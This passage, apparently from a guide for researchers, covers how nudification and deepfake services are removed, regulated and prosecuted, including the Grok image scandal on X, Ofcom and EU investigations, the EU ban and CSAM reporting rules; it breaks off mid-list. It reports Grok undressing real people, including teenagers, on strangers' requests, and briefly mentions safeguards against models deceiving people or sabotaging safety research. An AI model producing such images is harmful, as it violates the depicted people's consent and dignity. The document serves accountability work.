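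Copyright is a poor substitute for a right to have such pictures removed. It normally belongs to whoever took the original photograph, so the classmate could claim a selfie but not a school portrait. The claimant also has to give contact details, which may reach the person who posted the picture.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in the United States on 19 May 2025, was meant to close this gap. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. X now has a legal reason to answer the kind of report it ignored in the audit, so the 2024 result may not describe what it does today.

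In a June white paper, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) still describe reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors. They argue that platforms would have to change their design to meet the law's intent. The paper appeared only a few weeks after the removal duty took effect, which is too soon to judge the duty's results. Even with a deadline, victims have to collect their evidence from the same platform that will rule on their complaint, a problem Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*.

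The removal duty also does little about the tools, because an app that makes a picture and sends it privately to a customer has published nothing for the classmate to report. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) makes this criticism of laws in the United States, France and Australia, which take effect only after a picture exists and somebody has found it. Shultz audited 5,872 members of parliament in the European Union and found that 138 women and nine men appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes. That comparison is weak evidence of whether such a law would work if widely enforced, since a website can be run from outside the politician's country.

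Search engines can keep listing a site's pages after the site is gone. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake domain, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google. A researcher who gets a site removed should also report its URLs to search engines, because the listings may reveal who was depicted even when the links are dead.

### Where removed services go

The best evidence on displacement comes from Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. Some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who then campaigned for the forum's suppliers to drop it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened next, using a complete record of the forum's public posts.

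Cloudflare, which had protected the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic, withdrew on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, suspended its service two days later. Another protection company, DiamWall, and the provider of one of the forum's web addresses dropped the forum on 15 September. Several of the roughly 15 top-tier internet carriers later refused to carry its traffic. The forum was completely down for a week in September and another in October before its owner found a route through other carriers.

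Activity, users and traffic all fell by about half. Around 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Newcomers arrived, and their posts grew more toxic during their first weeks. The campaigners lost interest after a few weeks, while the owner kept working on the site. Activity returned to its earlier level at some point after the study period. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment away from the forum, so they could not tell whether its targets were safer.

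They call this perhaps the best result anyone could expect, given how many companies took part. Earlier withdrawals by single suppliers had achieved less. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal had all banned the forum in 2016 without affecting its activity. When DreamHost ended the forum's domain registration in 2021, it gave the owner 14 days to find another registrar.

Losing a payment firm should hurt a nudification service more than a forum, because the service needs income. Its customers also have no community to hold them together, so if its address changes, the operator may have to pay for advertising to win them back. But those customers can go to a rival that sells the same thing, which leaves the classmate in just as much danger even though the operator has lost money.

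Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this kind of movement after MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed. The site had opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. It shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.

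Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied 4chan and two other websites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same website into a weighted mix whose activity had matched the deepfake section's before the events, then compared the two for 23 weeks afterwards.

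| Website and section | Average weekly difference from the forecast |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts and 111 more contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated images | 103 more posts and 11 more contributors |
| Website B, fakes and celebrities | No significant change in posts |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |

Of 1,000 opening posts examined in the 4chan section, 86% were requests for a sexual deepfake of somebody. The people named were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

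The increases are consistent with displacement, but displacement from MrDeepfakes cannot easily account for all of them. That site recorded 48,734 posts over several years, an average of fewer than 200 a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Demand was probably growing anyway. The increase on Website A also began in March, before either event, and the 4chan result is less certain because the method could compare it with only nine other sections. The study does not test the Act's removal duty, because its data end in September 2025, eight months before that duty took effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three websites were taking anything down.

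Cutting off payments has a similar record. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier work in which operators replaced lost income with cryptocurrency, less reputable advertising networks or sales on other platforms. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment firms withdrew, but it also changed its content rules, expecting closer scrutiny. Pressure seems to work better on a company that wants to keep its mainstream suppliers than on one that already operates without them.

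Removal still helps. A service makes no pictures while it is down, and new customers may not follow it to an unfamiliar address. But a researcher should check whether the service has returned, perhaps after a day, a week and a month, and keep the evidence that links the new version to the old one. A supplier can act on a second report much faster if it only has to confirm that the service is the same.

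### Whether private firms should decide

Asking suppliers to act lets private companies close a service without a trial. They may be wrong about the facts or the law, or give in to whoever complains loudest. The method used to remove a nudification app could also remove a clinic's website or a dissident's blog. Vu and colleagues warn that political pressure on infrastructure companies will grow once activists have shown that it works.

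Courts are slower, though, and people can be harmed during the delay. Vu and colleagues think that if a regulator had sought a court order against each of Kiwi Farms' suppliers in turn, each step would have taken months instead of hours, and the forum's owner could have moved the forum between steps. Cloudflare tried to work with the police, but acted alone when it judged that the threat to life was growing faster than the police could respond.

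A supplier ending a contract also differs from a judge declaring a service illegal. The operator agreed to the supplier's terms, and Vu and colleagues treat a decision to stop serving it as a contractual matter. This argument is convincing for a payment firm or model provider that has competitors. It is weaker for an internet backbone carrier, because few others can replace it and a website that all of them refuse is in practice banned. Vu and colleagues set a higher standard for government action against a whole community. They say such action should be necessary and proportionate, the law should make clear in advance what is illegal, and a neutral person should find the facts.

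An app that advertises fake nudes of any woman whose photograph a customer uploads breaks most suppliers' written rules, and staff can confirm this by opening one page. A general image generator whose filter sometimes fails is harder to judge, and a host that shut it down would also cut off many harmless users. The researcher should ask for something narrower in that case, such as a repaired filter or the removal of particular pictures, and leave a regulator or court to decide whether to close the service.

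A researcher can also make a wrong decision less likely and easier to reverse. For example, a complaint based only on the name of the database Fowler found could have taken SocialBook offline by mistake. The report should separate what the researcher saw from what they infer about the owner, and include any evidence against that inference. Suppliers should give the operator a reason and a way to appeal. They can do this after suspending the service if a warning would give a complicit operator time to destroy evidence.

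## Regulators

A regulator is a public body that enforces a particular set of laws. Unlike a supplier, which can stop serving an operator but can't make it explain itself, a regulator can demand internal documents, run its own tests, impose fines and order changes. Some regulators can also ban a product. A regulator can use these powers even if the operator denies everything, provided it has jurisdiction over the operator. But no regulator can test every product it covers, and many cases start with evidence from outsiders.

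### Volkswagen

Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A manufacturer can't sell a new model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that it meets the emission limits. The certification tests take place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had engineers at West Virginia University measure emissions from diesel cars on real roads.

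The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them through Californian cities and the countryside. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and a Volkswagen Passat at 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator.

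The BMW's result made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads, and the laboratory result made it unlikely that the Volkswagens were broken. In its May 2014 report, the team called the cars A, B and C and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

CARB and the EPA took the findings to Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 Volkswagen began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars and found that they still emitted far too much. The agencies then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 it admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. The EPA announced this on 18 September, 16 months after the engineers'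 report. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen was complicit and used the delay. It admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that employees had used software updates to make the device better at recognising a test. If the engineers had reported only to Volkswagen, they might have helped it hide the software and left nobody able to test the cars again.

The regulators' strongest leverage was the certificate, because Volkswagen could not sell its next models without one. Most AI services need no approval before launch, so an AI regulator usually starts with a product that people already use and has less to withhold.

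### Which regulator covers which harm

No single authority covers every harm an AI service can cause. The table lists the main kinds, with examples from Britain, the European Union and the United States.

| Kind of law | Who enforces it | AI harms it covers | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Illegal images shared on a platform; children's access to pornography | Demand information; fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
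| Digital Services Act (DSA) | The European Commission for the largest platforms; a national coordinator for the rest | Illegal content, and a large platform's failure to assess risks | Demand information; fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | Banned AI systems, including nudification tools | Take a system off the market; fine up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
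| Data protection | National data protection authorities | Leaked or misused photographs and messages | Order a company to stop using data or delete it; fine |
| Consumer protection | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | False promises about safety or privacy; unfair practices | Demand documents and testimony; obtain orders, including bans on a line of business |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | A large developer's failure to follow its own safety plan | Sue for civil penalties |

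Several regulators could have an interest in the nudification app. In the EU, the market surveillance authority deals with its fake nudes, and the data protection authority deals with its open folder of photographs. If the operator deceives customers by promising to delete their uploads and then keeping them, a consumer protection authority could also have an interest. Once a customer posts a picture of the classmate on a social network, the network's regulator has an interest too.

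A regulator is harder to ignore than a researcher. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The site has now introduced age checks.

Some regulators can also act against an operator through its suppliers. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court must find the order appropriate and proportionate. Getting a court order is slower than asking a payment firm directly, but a judge decides instead of a private company, and the supplier has to comply.

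### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok into X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to undress the person in the picture, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Nearly all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes threads in which teenagers asked Grok for harmless pictures of themselves, and Grok then complied when other users asked it to sexualise them.

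Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the most widely quoted estimate.

| Who | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, classified by Google's Gemini model; a person checked 100 | 53% contained people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
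| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, classified with the help of AI | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million images, including about 23,000 of children |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Grok's posts on X | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's calculation. The group counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, and each sampled image represented about 231 on X, which gives the estimated total of 3 million. The margin of sampling error is about 30,000 either way at 95% confidence.

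The estimate for children is less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives it as 23,338, based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors also matter more when the images being counted are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one image in 400 would add 50 false cases to a sample of 20,000, so a person should check every image it flags.

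The gap between 65% and 41% is far too large to be sampling error. CCDH counted men, women and children, while The New York Times (2026) counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Bouchaud's figure measures clothing, so it would include a swimwear model who had asked for the picture. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, and did not determine whether anyone had consented. The studies show that Grok made sexual images of people on an enormous scale, but a regulator applying a consent law also needs individual cases like the threads Bouchaud found.

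### How X responded

Musk wrote in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, though X could have switched the feature off. On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying customers, and on 14 January it added technical limits on using it to undress real people.

The changes had an effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that on 13 and 14 January fewer than 10% of Grok's images there showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. AI Forensics took this measurement as the last limits were arriving, so earlier changes probably caused much of the fall. Grok's separate website and app still produced more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*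 also reports that the app still undressed real people after X's restriction.

CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample were still accessible in mid-January. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding new material that appeared to show minors. It reported this to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a "trusted flagger" whose notices platforms must prioritise under the DSA.

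X may have been careless when it launched the feature, but carelessness can't explain its conduct by 9 January, when everyone involved knew what Grok was doing. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it, but also meant that X was paid for it. The number of images on X then fell quickly, which suggests that the company had a remedy all along. It also left the separate app able to produce worse images, which looks indifferent at best.

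### Ofcom's investigation

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X introduced its first restriction on the day of the deadline. Other governments and the media were also putting pressure on X, so the restriction can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. When X announced its technical limits, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. It also did its own testing, as CARB had done with Volkswagen. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

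Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, explains how the case then narrowed. Ofcom had found a different problem on X, where accounts that had not proved their users' age could still see pornography under certain conditions. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images made without consent and CSAM.

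Concentrating on the worst harm is sensible, but nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still deciding whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. If it finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before it can reach a final decision or impose a fine.

The Online Safety Act also limits what Ofcom can investigate. Katten, a law firm, explains that an AI image shared on a social network counts as user content, just like a photograph. But a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A private nudification app does generate pornography, so it has to keep children out, but that duty does little to protect the classmate. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for lacking age checks, not for making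 fake nudes of people without their consent.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to look for serious risks in their services and reduce them. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them.

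Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. One report treated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid this duty by calling a built-in chatbot a separate product.

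Vergnolle's finding is useful because it doesn't depend on estimating how many images Grok made. Anyone can check that Grok is missing from the three reports, and the omission is directly relevant to a legal duty. X may still have assessed Grok in internal documents, which the Commission, unlike Vergnolle, can demand.

The Commission had already asked X about Grok on 19 September 2025, including about antisemitic posts from that summer. IT-Online reproduces a Commission statement that mentions this request. X therefore knew before the new feature launched that the Commission was concerned about the chatbot.

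Vergnolle also describes intense US government pressure on Europe to relax its enforcement of the DSA. Such pressure could delay a decision against an American company or reduce a fine, but a slow case alone doesn't prove that the pressure had an effect. An earlier DSA case against X, opened in December 2023, took two years to produce a €120 million fine. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case about scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and it had reached only preliminary findings by 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Grok case takes as long as X's earlier one, a decision will come in early 2028.

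### How long each step took

*Follow-Up* (2026), published on 6 January by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, mentions an analysis the company had released the week before. The first outside report therefore came within about six days of the feature's launch. The table counts from the launch, so it overstates the time since that report by at most about six days.

| Date | Official act or company response | Days since launch |
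|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X | 7 |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits | 16 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its investigation | 28 |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree to ban nudification tools | 129 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation | 289 |
| 2 December | The EU ban begins to apply | 338 |

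Both regulators opened their cases within a month, which is fast. Neither seems to have published a finding about the sexual images by 5 December, day 341. X made its main changes in the first 16 days, when it faced questions and bad publicity but no penalty. A regulator's opening letter may therefore help current victims more than its eventual decision, at least when the operator is a famous company that wants to keep operating in the country.

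### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU responded to Grok and the smaller nudification services by changing the AI Act. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and gave companies until 2 December to comply with the new ban.

The ban covers AI systems that generate CSAM, or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that companies may not put such a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, and that the ban also applies to anyone who uses a system to create this material. The ban therefore covers general image generators and chatbots as well as apps that advertise fake nudes. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, adds that someone who removes the safeguards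 from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version.

This closes much of the gap left by laws that apply only after someone has published a picture. The app's operator can now have broken the law even if the classmate has not found a picture online.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The other site, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One morning is too soon to judge the ban, but the operators had had four months' notice.

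National authorities have to enforce it, and some were not ready. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. Ireland's AI office was five months old. Austria had not named an authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026), so a researcher there had no obvious place to send a complaint on the first day.

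The Commission also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about what they were doing to stop the spread of these tools. Those companies have large offices in Europe and a lot to lose, which may not be true of the operators. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that the DSA's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They want app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve.

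The AI Act also sets a lower maximum fine for small operators. The usual maximum is €35 million or 7% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so the fine can't exceed 7% of a year's turnover, which is less than 26 days' sales.

In the earlier worked example, an operator earned $5,000 a day from the harm. If it had no other income, the largest possible fine would be about $128,000, or $1,419 a day over the example's 90 days. Bad publicity costing the operator $2,000 a day would bring the total to $3,419, well short of the $5,911 needed to make it stop, even if the authority were certain to collect the fine. For a small complicit operator, an order that takes the app off the market, and that its suppliers obey, matters much more than a fine.

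### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general AI regulator. The FTC can act against most unfair or deceptive business practices, and it enforces the 48-hour removal requirement in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The FTC's best precedent for a service that is harmful by design is a stalkerware case. In 2021 it banned SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring phones, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also ordered the company to delete the data it had collected and to warn the people whose phones it had monitored, neither of which a supplier could have required. The FTC's complaint covered both the secret spying and poor security, including a 2018 breach that exposed about 2,200 people's data.

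The ban applied to Zuckerman personally, so renaming the app would not have made it legal. Even so, TechCrunch reported in 2022 that developers linked to Zuckerman's company were running another monitoring app, SpyTrac. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to lift the ban, and it refused in December 2025. A personal ban gives a regulator grounds to act again without proving its whole case again, but somebody still has to notice the new app. The regulator also has to be able to enforce the ban where the person is. 1Byte, the company behind TheTruthSpy, is in Vietnam, where an FTC order would be hard to enforce.

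In 2026 the FTC also began to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. It can compel companies to hand over documents, which could let it check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's account of searching its own records for break-ins. Such inquiries could also make companies more reluctant to disclose incidents voluntarily, if they expect disclosure to lead to a demand for documents.

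### The complaint about OpenAI's safety plan

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

OpenAI had treated the model as posing a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's plan this rating required special safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded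 that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

The dispute is over what OpenAI's plan required. The complaint is strong if the plan made cyber risk alone the trigger, but it fails if the plan required both conditions. A clarification published on release day is weak evidence of what the earlier text meant, although internal drafts might support OpenAI's reading. The attorney general could demand those drafts, while the Midas Project had to argue from published documents.

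There seems to be no public record of the attorney general acting on the complaint by December 2026. A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to write vague plans, since a precise promise is easier to break. Cattell and colleagues' proposal has a similar weakness, because the vendor writes the card that defines what counts as a flaw in its system.

### Turning a finding into a complaint

A regulator needs to know which law the operator has broken and how its staff can confirm it. The researcher should find the exact wording of the rule, list its parts and give evidence for each. For a complaint about the nudification app under the EU ban, the list might look like this:

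| What the complaint has to establish | Evidence a researcher can provide |
|---|---|
| The app makes realistic intimate images | A dated recording of a test, from upload to result |
| It does this to identifiable people | Advertisements that invite customers to upload a picture of anyone they know |
| It doesn't obtain their consent | The full upload process, with nothing more than a box for the customer to tick |
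| It lacks adequate safeguards | Repeated tests, including any uploads that the app refused |
| It is available in the EU | Access from a named member state, prices in euros or figures for EU visitors |

Testing the app is difficult because a researcher must not create the harm in order to prove it. Mantzarlis used a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None of ten nudification sites rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment and six showed a nude result for free. This shows that the sites readily produce such images. It doesn't quite prove that they would do so to a real person without consent, because a site could in theory detect that the person in the picture wasn't real. An adult researcher who uploads their own photograph tests the site on a real person, but one who has consented.

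Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or creating a safe harbour for tests with real photographs that people have donated. Until then, a researcher can describe this gap in the evidence and ask the authority to fill it by demanding the operator's records, which might include its list of blocked uploads, complaints and any checks it made for consent. The West Virginia engineers could not read Volkswagen's software either, but CARB knew what to ask because of their measurements.

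Comparing similar products strengthens the complaint, as testing a BMW alongside the Volkswagens did in the diesel emissions case. If a researcher runs the same harmless test on three similar image generators and two refuse it, the third's operator will find it harder to argue that safeguards are impossible. The complaint should include the results for all three.

Other laws need different evidence. An FTC complaint about deception should pair the company's promise with evidence of what it did, such as a promise on its privacy page to delete uploads and a dated record showing old photographs still in the folder. A DSA complaint about a large platform could point to a risk missing from its published reports, as Vergnolle did with Grok.

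The DSA and the AI Act also differ on who may complain. EU residents can take a suspected breach of the DSA to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that an operator has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, so the classmate can complain without having used the app. Before sending anything, a complainant should ask whether the authority will give their name to the operator.

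## Police, prosecutors and courts

Regulators mostly act against companies, but police and prosecutors can also pursue the people who run them, and courts can hear claims from people the companies harm. A researcher can supply evidence for both kinds of case but does not control them.

### When an operator commits a crime

An operator commits a crime only if it does something that a particular criminal law forbids, usually knowingly or on purpose. Breaking a payment firm's terms is a breach of contract, and an operator that breaks the EU's ban on nudification tools faces a regulatory fine. A careless operator therefore seldom commits a serious crime, but it may do so if it carries on after somebody tells it what its service does. A dated report that the operator ignored can later help to prove that it knew.

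The most obvious law may not cover even a complicit operator. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publication, so it covers a student who posts a picture from a nudification app but perhaps not the operator that made the picture.

The first person sentenced under the Take It Down Act was a user. Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how an Ohio woman went to the police after receiving threats and fake sexual images of herself. The sender was James Strahler, who had been posing as a sympathetic friend and kept harassing her after his arrest. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child abuse and publishing digital forgeries. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in September. The Act allows at most two years for forgeries of adults and three for those of minors, so most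 of his sentence must reflect his other crimes.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio reports in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* that Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. His conviction does not shut down any of them. The other two defendants Beck had found by July 2026 were also accused of uploading pictures, not of running a tool.

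Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Under a law like this, prosecutors don't have to show that the operator published anything.

### What the police need

A researcher's recording is useful in court only if somebody can show that it is genuine. The researcher should keep the original file unedited and work from a copy. They should compute a cryptographic hash of the original, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A log should record the web address, the date and time, the device, the hash and everyone who has held the file since. A defence lawyer can use a gap in the log to suggest that someone tampered with the recording, though a gap doesn't always make the evidence worthless. The researcher may also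 have to testify about how they made the recording.

Covering victims' faces is right for a report to a payment firm, but the police need the uncovered version, unless it may be CSAM.

Investigators then have to connect the service to a person, which outsiders often can't do. Investigators can demand account records from a host, follow payments and search homes. Account records may disappear within months, but American investigators can require a provider to preserve them for 90 days, and extend that once, while they seek a court order. Researchers have no such power, but they can list the operator's suppliers in a complaint so the police know where to send these requests.

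The OnlyFake case shows how long a criminal investigation can take. OnlyFake sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences that could get customers past a bank's identity checks. 404 Media exposed it in February 2024. Gadget Review's *U.S. Arrests OnlyFake Operator Accused of Selling 10,000 AI-Generated Fake IDs* reports that FBI agents then bought fake documents from the site in May and June. A researcher should not do the same, since a private person who buys a fake passport may be committing a crime. The site's operator, Yurii Nazarenko, had deleted emails and moved payments through several cryptocurrency wallets.

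Romania extradited Nazarenko, the creator of OnlyFake, in September 2025, according to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. He could have received 15 years, but the judge decided that the year he had already served was enough, Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports. The case took 28 months from the exposé to the sentence, even though he pleaded guilty and journalists had done some of the early work. Law360 calls the site AI-driven, but prosecutors didn't need an AI law because selling fake passports is illegal however they are made.

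Jurisdiction is a further difficulty because makers of deepfake pornography spread their assets across several countries to evade the police, according to CyberScoop. Two websites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, published sexual forgeries of famous women. Italian police alerted US authorities, who opened an investigation in October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* explains that US authorities could share their evidence with France through the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June 2026, and the US government announced two days later that it had seized both domains.

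Eight months is quick for a case involving three countries. The American company that manages all .com addresses must obey US courts, so investigators can seize a .com address wherever its owner lives. The owner can still register a new address under another country's domain ending. A researcher who isn't sure where an operator is based can report it in their own country and in the countries where its victims and suppliers are.

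### Child sexual abuse material

A researcher who saves CSAM as evidence may be committing a crime, and good intentions are generally no defence. In many countries this applies to AI-generated images too. US federal law gives a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This can protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but is unlikely to protect someone collecting images for a study.

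A researcher must not ask a model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to see whether it complies, because a successful test creates the illegal material. Anyone who comes across suspected CSAM should write down the address, the time and how they reached it, then close the page. They should not take a screenshot or send the image to a colleague, a journalist or the operator. If their browser or testing software may have saved a copy, they need a lawyer's advice.

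The lawful way to report is usually through a hotline. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from the public and from internet companies and makes them available to the police. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) accepts anonymous reports of web pages. Its analysts may lawfully look at the material. If they judge it illegal, they trace where it is hosted, work to have it removed and add its hash to a list that companies use to block copies. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, lists those in other countries. If a child may be in immediate danger, the researcher should call the police.

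The researcher can still report everything else about the service. A complaint to the police or a payment firm can include the service's advertisements, its prices and evidence of who owns it, as long as the researcher attaches no illegal images.

AI reporting forms give little guidance on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Longpre and colleagues found such guidance in only one of the 12 forms they compared, the AI Incident Database's. Google's bug bounty program sends CSAM reports to a separate channel for illegal content. Child-safety experts warned the designers of FLARE-AI that a reporting form could spread illegal images, so it makes sense that the system blocks CSAM reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the CSAM guidance doesn't settle when a researcher is liable.

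### Checking images without looking at them

In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to search for CSAM without anyone on its team viewing it. David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) examined LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. It contains nearly six billion links to pictures on the web, with captions, but not the pictures themselves. The search had four main steps:

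1. LAION had already given each entry a score for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. Thiel selected entries with high scores.
2. Thiel submitted their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a perceptual hash of each picture and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. A perceptual hash, unlike a cryptographic one, stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture.
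3. Thiel then looked for entries that were mathematically similar to the matches, since these might include abuse images missing from the lists.
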